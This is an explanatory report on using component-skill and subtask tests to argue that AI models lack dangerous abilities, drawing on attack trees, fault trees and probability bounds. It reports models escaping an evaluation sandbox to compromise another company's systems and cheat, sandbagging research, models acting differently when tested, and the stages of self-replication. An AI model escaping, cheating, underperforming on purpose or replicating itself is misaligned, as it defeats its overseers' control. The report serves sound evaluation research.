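# Component-skill and subtask tests as evidence about whole dangerous tasks

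## What is a component test, and why not test the whole task?

A component test measures one skill, or one step, that a larger task seems to require. In AI safety the larger task is usually a dangerous one, such as breaking into a company's network and taking control of it. AI developers, and public bodies such as the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), test new models for such abilities in dangerous-capability evaluations, and the results influence who may use a model and under what safeguards. Evaluators can seldom let a model attempt the dangerous task, so they test it on pieces of the task and infer from the results whether it could do all of it. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) write that Google DeepMind typically uses the results to argue that a model lacks the capabilities that misuse would require, and so needs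 no mitigations. This is called an inability argument.

### A harmless example and the basic terms

Suppose an AI agent, a language model that can act through software tools, is asked to earn some money, rent a server with it, install a program on the server, and keep the program running for a month. The job is harmless, but its stages resemble those of a dangerous ability that *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) calls "autonomous replication and adaptation". A system has this ability to the extent that it can make money, use it to buy computing power, install itself on new machines, and switch strategies when one fails.

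The *whole task* is the complete job, from its starting conditions to its final result. The server agent's whole task runs from an empty account to the thirtieth day of uninterrupted service. A dangerous task ends in the harm. Starting conditions affect how hard the whole task is, so an agent that begins with a funded account has an easier one. Kinniment and colleagues chose not to require their agents to escape a developer's control first, because someone might already have stolen or leaked the model.

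An *end-to-end run* is an attempt at the whole task, or at a full simulation of it, with no help between steps. Leaving the server agent alone for the month would be one. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports another, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, was the first to finish it, in three of ten attempts.

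A *component skill* is an ability that the whole task seems to require, such as understanding a server's error messages. A *subtask* is a piece of the whole task that evaluators can set and grade separately, such as renting a server of a given size with a funded account. Skills and subtasks do not correspond one to one. Understanding error messages helps with both installing the program and keeping it running, while renting a server takes several skills, so a failure to rent one does not show which skill was missing.

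A *milestone*, or checkpoint, is an observable point of progress within a task, such as when the rented server first accepts a login. The work of reaching it is a *subtask*. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) uses "milestone" for the subtasks themselves, but separate terms are clearer. Some tests have many milestones. *ReplicatorBench* (2026), which has agents repeat published social science studies, divides the work into three stages and has 3,128 gradable checkpoints for its 39 studies, about eighty per study.

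A *proxy task* is a safer or cheaper task that stands in for the real one. For example, evaluators might have the server agent earn play money in a mock marketplace. Kinniment and colleagues tested whether agents could trick a student into giving up a password. The student had consented, and the human overseers were to redirect any emails to themselves and play the student's part.

The *scaffold* is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns. For the server agent, it would be the program that runs each command the model writes, shows the model the output and prompts it for the next command. The same model with a different scaffold is a different agent. Kinniment and colleagues built four agents from three language models and three scaffolds, and they say that their results describe those agents and "do not upper-bound the risk from a particular model".

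### Why evaluators test parts

The most obvious reason not to test the whole task is that carrying it out may be a crime or a catastrophe. In its example protocol for evaluating autonomous systems, METR, the organisation behind the tests by Kinniment and colleagues, lists legal and ethical restrictions among the obstacles to realistic tasks. Simulation removes most of the danger, but not all. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes a case that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation escaped their isolated environment and compromised the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the evaluation.

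In biology, evaluators often test written work instead of laboratory work. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. It also cites a laboratory trial with 153 participants, which found no significant effect of AI on completing a multistage procedure. The trial used models from mid-2025, and the two studies are not a controlled comparison, but they show why evaluators cannot assume that a result on written work will hold in the laboratory.

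Testing the whole task is also expensive. METR wanted a protocol that a small team could complete in about a month on a few million dollars, and the hardest tasks in its suite would each take a skilled person between 64 and 256 hours. More realistic tests cost even more. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) think that cyber evaluations now need live defenders who can detect and counter an attack, since models have outgrown simpler settings, and warn that these tests are much more complex and expensive to build. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, a working draft from a company that evaluates models' cyber abilities, sorts tests into three levels. Task-level tests measure a single ability but no sequencing. Path-level tests cover a sequence of steps along one branch of an attack. Campaign-level tests simulate the full attack, with several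 possible paths, and are hard to design.

Success may also be too rare to observe. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the first success takes 1/*p* attempts on average, which is a thousand attempts for a task that the agent completes one time in a thousand. AISI allowed each run on its simulated networks up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of words that language models read and write), so a thousand runs could use 100 billion. Evaluators learn little from a short series of attempts when success is rare. An agent with a one-in-a-hundred chance of success will fail ten times in a row with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. Højmark and colleagues point out that even a low probability of success may be unacceptable for a sufficiently dangerous task, and an attacker can try more than once.

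Splitting the task makes rare success easier to study. Suppose that each of the server agent's four stages succeeds one time in ten, and that the chances multiply. The whole job then succeeds one time in 10,000. But if evaluators give the agent a *prepared start* at each stage, as if it had already completed the earlier ones, they can expect to see every stage succeed at least once after about forty attempts in total. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) connects the use of prepared starts with this rarity of complete successes. Estimating the probability of completing the whole task from the stage results requires further assumptions, which differ between estimation methods.

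Assessing the parts of a task separately also shows where an agent fails. *DVBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents check the designs of computer chips, counts a run as a success only if the finished work meets every criterion. It also grades the agent's early planning documents separately, because the final result can hide weaknesses at the start. The same concern shaped the tests by Kinniment and colleagues. Their agents often failed to open accounts with web services, so the team supplied working credentials for most tasks. If every task had begun with a sign-up page, the dozen tests would largely have measured the same obstacle.

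The last reason to test components is early warning. Pistillo and Stix (2024), in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, compare a dangerous capability to burgling a vault. The thief must be a competent locksmith, which first takes steady hands and some knowledge of locks, so an observer who tracks these simpler skills gets notice before anyone opens the vault. Pistillo and Stix want developers to report the corresponding skills in AI models to government institutes as soon as they find them. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, object that nothing guarantees this order, since the simpler skills and the dangerous capability may arrive together, for instance if one underlying improvement produces both. Evaluators therefore have to establish that there is a gap between the two before they rely on component tests for early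 warning.

### Four claims that a component result may support

Evaluators and their readers draw at least four different conclusions from component results, and evidence for one does not necessarily support another.

One conclusion is that a model that fails part of a task cannot do the whole. Kinniment and colleagues chose their twelve tasks with this in mind. They were fairly confident that an agent able to replicate and adapt under messy real-world conditions could solve most or all of the twelve. Their four agents completed only the easiest tasks, so they concluded that the agents were far from having this ability. Since a capable agent might still fail a task or two, their conclusion depends on the agents having failed many tasks rather than any particular one.

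A model that passes a test of every component may still be unable to do the whole task. Irregular reports that models commonly perform well on individual tasks but fail when they have to put the tasks in order or recover from their own mistakes. Some evaluators therefore draw only limited conclusions from a pass. In *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025), outside assessors gave Amazon's model 120 biology prompts and found a capability they judged "necessary but not sufficient" for the company's critical threshold. On that reading, a pass removes one reason to think the model is safe, but does not show that it is dangerous.

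A partial score can also mislead people about how close a model is to completing the whole task, because it gives every step the same weight. On AISI's simulated network, Claude Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. Opus 4.6 may have been less than halfway to completing the task, since the remaining 16 steps may be the hard ones. Pass-or-fail scoring has a different problem, which is that a model that carries out 90% of a process correctly and fails at the last step scores zero. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) points this out and suggests measuring full completion when the worry is that a model will act alone, and average success on subtasks when the worry is that it will help a human attacker with particular steps.

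Finally, a trend in performance on the parts may help predict when a model will succeed at the whole task. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two simulated attacks, and finds that performance rises in proportion to the logarithm of the computing power each model may use during the test, with no plateau observed. Such trends can change pace, as the title of Help Net Security's May 2026 article *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* suggests. The article also quotes AISI's researchers cautioning against treating any one benchmark result as a precise measure of capability. Such a forecast depends on the trend continuing and on progress on the parts remaining connected to completion of the whole.

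The rest of this report mainly examines the claim that if a model fails one part of a task, it cannot do the whole task. This claim is the one that supports releasing a model without further safeguards, so an error in it leaves a dangerous model in circulation without them.

### "It cannot rent a server"

In the running example the claim takes a simple form. Evaluators give the agent a funded account and ask it to rent a server. It fails ten times out of ten, and they reason as follows:

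1. To do the whole task, the agent must rent a server.
2. The agent cannot rent a server.
3. Therefore, the agent cannot do the whole task.

The argument is valid, so anyone who wants to resist the conclusion has to dispute a premise. Both are open to dispute.

The evidence for premise 2 is that the evaluators observed ten failures, but the agent may have a skill that the test missed. Perhaps the hosting company sends a code by text message and the scaffold has no way to receive one. Perhaps a clearer prompt or additional training would have been enough. Evaluators call the effort to bring out a model's best performance *elicitation*, and Barnett and Thiergart maintain that there is no principled way to tell when it has succeeded. Shah and colleagues concede that, in their own approach, it would be naive to infer from testers' failure to cause harm with a model that outsiders will fail too,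 since a bad actor may try much harder than the testers did.

Premise 1 can be false even if premise 2 is true, because the skill may not be needed. The agent could use a hosting service's free tier, pay a freelancer to set up the machine, or talk somebody into lending one. METR's protocol explicitly counts a system as autonomous when it gets human help by hiring or manipulating people, so hiring the freelancer does not disqualify the run. Gekker and colleagues note that threats often have multiple paths to harm. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues, who derive formal limits on risk from records of failed tests, have to assume that the agent cannot skip any milestone and has no alternative route.

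More testing helps with only one of these weaknesses. A thousand more attempts at the hosting company's website, with the best scaffold available, might leave no reasonable doubt that the agent cannot rent a server, but they would not show whether it can hire a freelancer.

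## When is a skill necessary for a task?

A skill is necessary for a task only if every available route to the result uses it. A *route* is a set of steps that is enough to complete the whole task. Evaluators defending the premise that the agent must rent a server would therefore have to show that every available route includes renting one. Security engineers, reliability engineers and philosophers have all worked on versions of this problem, mostly without considering AI.

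### Steps joined by AND, routes joined by OR

Schneier (1999), in *Attack Trees*, puts an attacker's goal at the root of a tree and the ways of reaching it on the branches below. To open a safe, for example, an attacker can pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or install it badly so that it is easy to open later. Schneier joins these at an OR node because they are alternatives. Learning the combination by eavesdropping requires both listening in on a conversation and getting the owner to say the combination during it, so he joins these two steps at an AND node. An earlier "threat tree" by Weiss, which the survey *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013) reproduces, also starts from a feared event at the root.

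Each node at the bottom of the tree is marked possible or impossible, and two rules determine the values of the nodes above. An OR node is possible if any of its children is possible, and an AND node is possible only if all of its children are. In Schneier's example, the two possible attacks are cutting the safe open and bribing the owner to reveal the combination.

If a step is impossible, an AND node directly above it is impossible too, but an OR node directly above it remains possible as long as one of the alternatives is possible. A failed component test therefore rules out the whole task only if all the other alternatives are also impossible at every OR node between the failed step and the root.

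Schneier also puts prices on the nodes. An OR node costs as much as its cheapest child, and an AND node costs the sum of its children. The cheapest attack on the safe that needs no special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to the person who knows the combination. If the owner pays this person more and the necessary bribe rises to $80,000, the cheapest attack costs $60,000, presumably because the attacker hires thugs to make threats instead. Similarly, a skill missing from a model closes one route, and the whole task becomes as hard as the easiest remaining route.

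His larger example concerns PGP, a program for encrypting e-mail. Its users tended to worry about the length of the encryption key. But an attacker who can record what the victim types, or see the screen after the victim decrypts a message, does not need to break the encryption. Proof that the attacker could not break the encryption would therefore have been poor evidence that the messages were safe.

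### Path sets and cut sets

Reliability engineers ask which failures will stop a machine. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, sets out the method. One of its examples is a system that carries water to a reactor through a single valve and either of two pumps. Water flows if the valve is open and at least one pump is running. The valve and pump 1 therefore form a *minimal path set*, a smallest set of working parts that guarantees flow, and so do the valve and pump 2. A *minimal cut set* is a smallest set of failures that guarantees the water stops. The system has two of these, failure of the valve alone and failure of both pumps together.

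Each kind of set follows from the other. Water flows when

valve AND (pump 1 OR pump 2),

so it stops when the valve fails OR (pump 1 fails AND pump 2 fails). Negating the expression turns every AND into an OR and every OR into an AND.

For an AI agent, a path set is a route to completing the task, and a cut set is a combination of missing skills that blocks every route. A necessary skill belongs to every path set; in other words, it forms a cut set by itself. In the reactor example, the valve is necessary but neither pump is, so proving that pump 1 was broken would not show that the reactor had no water.

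The table lays out the server task in the same way, starting with the one route the evaluators had in mind and then adding two more.

| Routes on the list | Necessary steps | Other smallest combinations of failures that block every route |
|---|---|---|
| Earn money, rent a server, install the program, keep it running | All four | None |
| The same, plus: earn money, hire a freelancer who supplies a server with the program installed, keep it running | Earning money; keeping the program running | Renting and hiring; installing and hiring |
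| Both of these, plus: borrow a server, install the program, keep it running | Keeping the program running | Earning and borrowing; earning and installing; installing and hiring; renting, hiring and borrowing |

Each new route can shorten the list of necessary steps but never lengthen it, because a step has to appear in every route to stay on the list. An evaluator may therefore mistake an optional step for a necessary one by overlooking a route, or a necessary step for an optional one by including a route that would not work in practice. If the table also included a route in which the freelancer looks after the server for the month as well, the agent would not need to keep the program running itself, and no single step would be necessary any longer. To show that the agent cannot do the job, evaluators would then have to show that it fails at a combination of steps.

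A skill can still be necessary when none of the steps that use it is. If renting, hiring and borrowing all require the agent to read and answer e-mail, it needs that skill whichever it chooses. General abilities, such as keeping track of a plan over many days, are therefore more likely to be necessary than specific ones. Even so, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that not every harmful outcome requires broad excellence, and that several moderate abilities may be enough when a suitable workflow combines them.

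The ways to do a task are harder to list completely than the path sets of a machine. Vesely and colleagues can list every path set because a diagram of their system shows the parts to consider: one valve, two pumps, and pipes whose failures they choose to ignore. They warn that the analyst's choice of outer boundary for the system determines how comprehensive the analysis is. But nobody has a diagram of all the ways to get a program running on a server. Schneier's advice for finding attacks is to think of as many as possible, give the attack tree to somebody else to extend, and repeat, over several months if necessary. He admits that this process may still miss an attack.

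### Needed here, but not everywhere

A factor can be necessary for one route to an outcome without being necessary for the outcome itself. Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, considers a house fire that experts blame on a short circuit. The short circuit was not sufficient for the fire, which also required flammable material nearby and the absence of a sprinkler. It was not necessary either, since an overturned oil stove could also have started a fire. Mackie calls such a factor an *INUS condition*, meaning an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient.

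In his notation, *A* is an INUS condition of a result if, for some *X* and some *Y*, the formula

(*A* and *X*) or *Y*

states a necessary and sufficient condition of the result, while neither *A* nor *X* is sufficient alone. For the server agent, *A* is renting a server, *X* is everything else on that route, and *Y* stands for all the other routes. Renting is necessary only if there are no other routes, or if renting occurs in each of them as well. Mackie's own contrast is between sweets and yellow fever. Eating sweets causes tooth decay, but teeth also decay without sweets. The yellow fever virus, by comparison, is part of every sufficient condition for yellow fever, and so it is necessary for the disease.

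The distinction matters because an experiment that reveals an INUS condition can look like proof of necessity. Suppose that an agent completes the server job with a web browser but not without one. Mackie analyses comparisons like this, in which two cases differ in a single relevant factor and the result occurs in only one of them. He assumes that some combination of the factors under consideration, or some set of alternative combinations, is necessary and sufficient for the result. The comparison then shows that the factor belongs to at least one sufficient combination, and that no other sufficient combination was present in the case that failed. Other combinations may still exist. Without its browser, the agent had no other way to complete the job in that test, but it might have had one with a larger budget or a human contact. *Notes on Chapter 1 of Mackie's The Cement of the Universe*,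 a set of university notes on his later book, calls this weaker relation "necessary in the circumstances", meaning that the job would not have succeeded in those circumstances without the browser.

Mackie also holds that causes and conditions are relative to a background, which he calls the field. Someone who asks what causes influenza may want to know why some people catch it and others do not, or why only some of the people exposed to the virus fall ill. The virus explains the first difference but not the second, because everyone in the second group was exposed to it. The set-up of a component test is a field in this sense. When Kinniment and colleagues gave their agents working credentials, they made having an account part of the background, so their results on those tasks concern agents that already have one.

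A claim that a skill is necessary must specify the agent, its tools, its starting position and the help it can get. Schneier requires the same of attack trees. Somebody worried about organised crime has to consider bribery and blackmail, which somebody worried only about bored graduate students can usually ignore.

### Grounds for calling a skill necessary

Evaluators may call a skill necessary because the task logically requires it, because the task cannot be done without it under present conditions, because every route they have listed uses it, or because people customarily use it. Some of these reasons are stronger than others.

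Logic is the firmest ground for calling a skill necessary, but it applies only where the definition of the task rules out help and every other method. A program cannot run on a server for thirty days unless it is on the server, and no discovery will change that. But the definition requires only this result and leaves open who brings it about, so the agent can have a freelancer install the program.

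Many requirements hold only because of current conditions, such as hosting companies wanting to be paid and large models needing a great deal of memory. These requirements can lapse without any change in the model that the evaluators tested. For example, Zhou and Freeman (2026), writing for Anthropic in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, argue that a model does not strictly need a datacenter to run copies of itself. In their tests, a model with 9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), small by current standards, got a language model running on eight of nine types of hardware. The assumption that a datacenter is necessary depended on the size of capable models and on what cheap hardware could do, and both had changed.

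Often "necessary" means only that every route on the evaluators' list uses the skill. Earning money was necessary on the second list in the table but not on the third, although neither the world nor the agent had changed. A list like this is good evidence if people with relevant experience have tried hard to extend it and failed, but poor evidence if one person wrote it in an afternoon, and the finished tree doesn't show which happened. *An ontological lens on attack trees* (2025) makes a related criticism of the notation, that it cannot express an attacker's capabilities or the vulnerabilities and conditions that favour an attack. A branch marked "impossible" may be impossible by definition, too expensive this year, or merely something nobody has thought of a way to do yet. Evaluators who rely on such a branch should write down which of these they mean.

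The weakest reason to call a skill necessary is that people customarily use it. People who run servers learn to understand error messages because trying settings at random would take them far too long. An agent that can try hundreds of settings in an hour may get the program running with little understanding of what went wrong. If evaluators list the required skills by asking experts how they work, the list will include, along with the real requirements, skills that people need because their time and patience are limited but that an agent may not need.

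### A route with a zero in it

Suppose that the evaluators list only the renting route and estimate the agent's chance of completing each step, once it has completed the steps before. They put earning money, installing the program and keeping it running at 0.9 each. They put renting a server at 0, and suppose that they are right. The chance of completing the route is

0.9 × 0 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0,

and no number of further attempts will raise it.

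Now add the freelancer. The agent earns the money with probability 0.9, gets a freelancer to supply a working server with probability 0.2, and keeps the program running with probability 0.9. The chance of success by this route is

0.9 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.162,

or 16.2%. The chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.162)²⁰ ≈ 0.97.

An agent that fails to hire a freelancer four times out of five would still very probably finish the job if it had time for twenty attempts, although the evaluators' list implies it has no chance. Evaluators who did think of the freelancer and tested the hiring step three times would see three failures about half the time (0.8³ is 51%), and might rule out that route.

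The 97% assumes that the attempts are independent, as they would be if each depended on separate luck, such as whether a particular freelancer happened to answer. But the 16.2% might instead reflect the evaluators' uncertainty about a fixed fact, such as whether any freelancer will accept the only kind of payment the agent can make. All twenty attempts would then succeed or fail together, and the chance of at least one success would stay at 16.2%. Real cases presumably fall between these extremes.

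By the same arithmetic, evaluators could ignore the second route only if its chance of success per attempt were below about 0.05%, which would keep the chance of any success in 20 independent attempts below 1%. If the agent's chance of success at each of the other two steps is 0.9, it could succeed at hiring no more than about once in 1,600 tries.

### From a failed test to a bound

Evaluators seldom know that a probability is exactly zero or that they have listed every route. But they can ask how the inference from the failed test might be wrong, and how likely each error is.

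Let *F* be the event that the model failed the test of a skill. Let *S* mean that it has the skill all the same, *R* that it can complete some route without the skill, and *W* that it can do the whole task. If the model can do the whole task, it can complete at least one route. Either that route uses the skill, in which case the model has it, or the route does not, in which case the model can complete a route without it. So whenever *W* is true, *S* or *R* is true. The probability that at least one of two things is true is never more than the sum of their probabilities, and therefore

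P(*W* | *F*) ≤ P(*S* | *F*) + P(*R* | *F*).

If a model fails a test of the skill, the probability that it can still do the whole task is at most the probability that it has the skill despite failing plus the probability that it can do the task another way. If evaluators put these probabilities at 5% and 10%, the bound is 15%. The bound holds whether or not the two possibilities are independent.

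"Can" has to mean the same thing throughout, for instance that the model would succeed at least once in a hundred attempts on a given budget. If it means that the chance of success meets a threshold, a model may count as able to do a task but unable to do it by any single route. For example, a model with an independent 6% chance of success by each of two routes misses a 10% threshold on either one, but has about a 12% chance if it can try both.

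The argument about renting a server is a modus tollens, so its conclusion is certain if both premises are. Evaluators are never certain of both, and some of their doubt about each premise may carry over to the conclusion. In the worst case, the two premises are never false at the same time, and the doubts add up in full. Someone who is 95% sure that the model lacks the skill and 90% sure that it has no other route can therefore be at least 85% sure that it cannot do the task, but not necessarily 95% sure.

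P(*W* | *F*) also cannot be less than P(*R* | *F*), because a model that can complete a route without the skill can, by the definition of a route, do the whole task. With the same figures, the probability that the model can do the whole task is between 10% and 15%. Even if better testing of the skill reduced the 5% to zero, this probability would still be at least 10%.

Failing the test may be evidence about the other routes. An agent that cannot get through a hosting company's sign-up page is probably less able than average, and so less likely to manage a freelancer. This is a reason to lower P(*R* | *F*) somewhat, by an amount that depends on how strongly the two abilities are correlated in models of that kind.

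When a model fails tests of several skills, each failure gives an upper bound on the probability that it can do the whole task. The lowest bound holds, provided that the evaluators assess every probability in light of all the failures. If one skill gives a bound of 15% and another 9%, the probability is at most 9%. Multiplying the two to get 1.4% is justified only if there are grounds for treating the errors as independent. They may not be, because the same faulty scaffold can hide both skills and the same human helper can make both unnecessary.

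The 5% and the 10% in this example are guesses, and in practice the second figure in particular will depend on judgement. But evaluators who conclude from a failed test that the model cannot do the task are also guessing, because they treat the chance of another route as small enough to ignore. They do so without giving a figure that readers could dispute.

### Is each part of self-replication necessary?

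AISI's self-replication tests are a good case for applying these distinctions. AISI published the results in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* on 18 December 2025 (UK government, *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet*, 2025). The suite, RepliBench, has 20 evaluations, and AISI reports a trend for 11 of them. They cover four domains: obtaining a model's weights (the trained parameters needed to run it), obtaining computing power, replicating onto it, and persisting there. AISI ran each task ten times per model. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on the 11 tasks, and by summer 2025 two models had passed 60%.

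An average like this does not show whether a model can complete any full route to replication. A model that always completed seven of the 11 tasks and never completed the other four would score 64%. Its failures might not matter if the four were alternatives to tasks it could do, but if even one of them were necessary, the model could not replicate at all. The results by domain are more useful. In the third quarter of 2025, the five best models did well on simplified versions of the early stages (obtaining computing power and money) but struggled with the later ones (replicating onto the new machines and keeping access to them). AISI concluded that models were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions, where they would have to complete several actions in sequence without detection.

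AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* says the suite tracks capabilities that models would need to self-replicate successfully. Whether models would need a given capability depends on the domain.

A full copy of a model includes its weights by definition, so they have to reach the new machine. Whether obtaining them takes much skill depends on the model. A closed model would have to get its weights out of its developer's systems, while anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. AISI found that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months before them. A model's failure to extract guarded weights is therefore evidence about that model's ability to escape, but much weaker evidence about whether some fairly capable model could replicate. An agent that copied only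 its scaffold and kept using the model through its provider's service would not need the weights.

A copy needs computing power to run, but the model doesn't have to buy it. The suite's tasks include passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying computing power from a cloud provider, which are both part of the route in which the agent pays for computing power. Zhou and Freeman consider another route, in which copies run on cheap household devices that the model has taken over. A model that failed every purchasing task could not use the first route but might still be able to use the second. Models did well in this domain, so the inability argument never depended on it.

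Replicating onto the new machine comes closest to being logically necessary, because there is no replication without a running copy. But logic requires only the copy, which a human accomplice could install. Whether that counts depends on how the whole task is defined. METR's protocol would allow it if the model had hired or manipulated the accomplice. If the task is replication by a model alone, a failure in this domain rules out more than a failure in any other.

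How much persistence a model needs depends on the harm and on how fast the model copies itself. If the harm is done as soon as a second copy runs, that copy need not last. If the harm requires a growing population of copies, no single copy has to survive for long, because the population grows if each copy makes, on average, more than one successor before somebody removes it. Zhou and Freeman expect a replicator on household devices to have a doubling time of days, which is slow, so its copies would have to last for days rather than months. A test that required one copy to survive for a month would be stricter than the task requires.

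AISI's conclusion was therefore well founded for the models it had tested, mainly because they were weak at replication itself. Weakness at buying computing power would have supported the conclusion much less. Simplifying the tasks strengthens the inference in one way, because a model that fails an easy version of a step will usually fail the real one. But simplification can also remove options. If a test environment has one machine and one intended method, a model may fail because it lacks an alternative that it would have on the internet. AISI adds that it may underestimate what models can do, because it often cannot fine-tune them (train them further) and does not use the maximum computing power during tests. This affects the first term of the bound, which concerns whether the models really lacked the skill.

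The later-stage weakness has not lasted. Zhou and Freeman reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.2 and stronger models can replicate from start to finish in simplified evaluations, while models with 30 billion parameters or fewer complete many of the steps but make mistakes when combining them. Because the stronger models can complete every step of the simplified task, evaluators who want to argue that one of them cannot replicate would have to show that it fails at something the simplification leaves out, such as avoiding detection, and that every route to replication requires it.

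## When does a failed test show that the skill is missing?

The first term of the bound is the probability that a model has a skill even though it failed the test. It depends on how often models that have the skill fail the test. Suppose the server agent failed all ten attempts to rent a server. This is strong evidence that it lacks the skill only if an agent with the skill would very probably have succeeded at least once. An agent with the skill could still fail every time because ten attempts were too few, each attempt had too little time or too few tokens, or the scaffold or prompt was poor. The agent may also have refused or failed on purpose. The test environment may have been broken, or no run may have reached the rental page.

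### Ten failures in ten attempts

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, then *n* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find an upper limit on *p* at 95% confidence, evaluators look for the value that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

After ten failures in ten attempts, the upper limit on the success rate is about 26%. An agent that succeeds 26% of the time would still fail all ten attempts about one time in twenty, so ten failures cannot rule out that rate. The limit is 45% after five failures, 9.5% after thirty, and 3% after a hundred. Getting it below 1% takes 299 failures. From about thirty attempts upwards, 3/*n* is a good approximation of the limit, where *n* is the number of attempts.

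An estimate of the success rate would be lower than the limit. If evaluators had considered every success rate equally likely beforehand, after ten failures they would put the chance of success on the next attempt at 1/12, or about 8%. But an inability argument must use the limit, because it has to exclude dangerous success rates. Ten attempts per task was the standard in AISI's trends report, and AISI used five for recent models on its shorter cyber tasks. These numbers are adequate for an average over many tasks, but zero successes on any one task excludes very little.

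### Why one success in a hundred can matter

A success rate of 1% may be dangerous if attempts are cheap. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes reporting the expected cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. On a test involving a misused cryptographic scheme, a leading model succeeded in 1.7% of runs. Each run cost $3.81, so a success cost $224 on average. On a harder test, the success rate was 4.16% and each run cost $40.18, so a success cost $965 on average. Irregular argues that evaluators should treat such tasks as practically solved, since many attackers could afford these amounts.

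The zero-success limit gives a corresponding minimum cost per success for tasks that a model never solved. If *n* attempts at a cost of *c* each all fail, we can be 95% confident that the success rate is at most about 3/*n*. A success therefore costs at least about *nc*/3 on average, which is a third of the money spent. Evaluators who spent $10,000 without a success can conclude that one costs more than about $3,300 with that set-up, while those who stopped after $2 can exclude only costs below about 70 cents. Irregular uses the same two amounts to argue that evaluators should always report what they spent on an unsolved task.

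The argument assumes that an attacker can keep trying. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes environments that an attacker can reset, such as a program copied to the attacker's own computer, from those where earlier attempts have lasting effects, such as a login page that locks an account after several wrong passwords. An attacker with a 1% chance of success per attempt will almost certainly fail if limited to one attempt at a live system, but will almost certainly succeed at least once in a thousand private attempts.

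Before releasing gpt-oss, an open-weight model, OpenAI tested it on professional-level capture-the-flag problems, in which the solver exploits a weakness in a system to find a hidden piece of text. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the model would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of them. The researchers thought a well-resourced group could feasibly make that many attempts when searching published code for flaws, but that needing so many would probably deter anyone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

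### Failures that more attempts cannot expose

More attempts reduce only the part of the error that comes from bad luck. Suppose evaluators initially thought it equally likely that the agent had the skill and that it did not, and that an agent with the skill would succeed in one attempt in five. Such an agent fails ten times in a row with probability 0.8¹⁰, or 10.7%. After ten failures, the probability that the agent has the skill is therefore

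0.107 / (0.107 + 1) ≈ 10%.

Suppose there is also a 10% chance that something about the test makes every attempt fail, however skilled the agent is. An agent with the skill then fails all ten attempts with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.107, or about 20%, and the probability that an agent has the skill after ten failures rises to 16%. Ten thousand failures would reduce this only to 0.1/1.1, or about 9%.

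Refusal is a fault of this kind. The released version of gpt-oss scored zero on a set of long-form questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them, and repeating the test would have produced little except more refusals. After Wallace and colleagues trained a copy to comply with harmful requests and to use a web browser for biology, it scored above the human experts' baseline of about 20%.

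Every model will also fail a test that is broken, and broken tests are fairly common. InterCode CTF is a public set of 100 capture-the-flag problems written for high-school students. Wei and colleagues found that 10 of them were unsolvable and removed them. An evaluator who had not noticed would have recorded those ten as failures for any model, however capable.

Finally, a model might fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes an exercise in which one team trained some models to underperform on chosen tests and another team tried to identify them. Models can underperform deliberately when trained or instructed to, but it is less clear whether they do so spontaneously. By December 2025, AISI had searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its own tests without finding a model that reasoned openly about underperforming, although a few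 models noticed that they were being tested and acted differently. The search used an automated monitor to read the models' written reasoning, so it could have missed a model that did not write down its intention. AISI also found that its detection methods were less accurate on a more complex task, where deliberate failures are harder to distinguish from genuine mistakes.

### Budgets that run out

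AISI has six narrow cyber tasks that would take a human expert eight hours or more. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, limited to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, solved five of them every time and the sixth less reliably. When AISI removed the limit, the model solved the sixth on every attempt too. AISI keeps the limit so that it can compare models over time, but here it made the test understate the model's ability.

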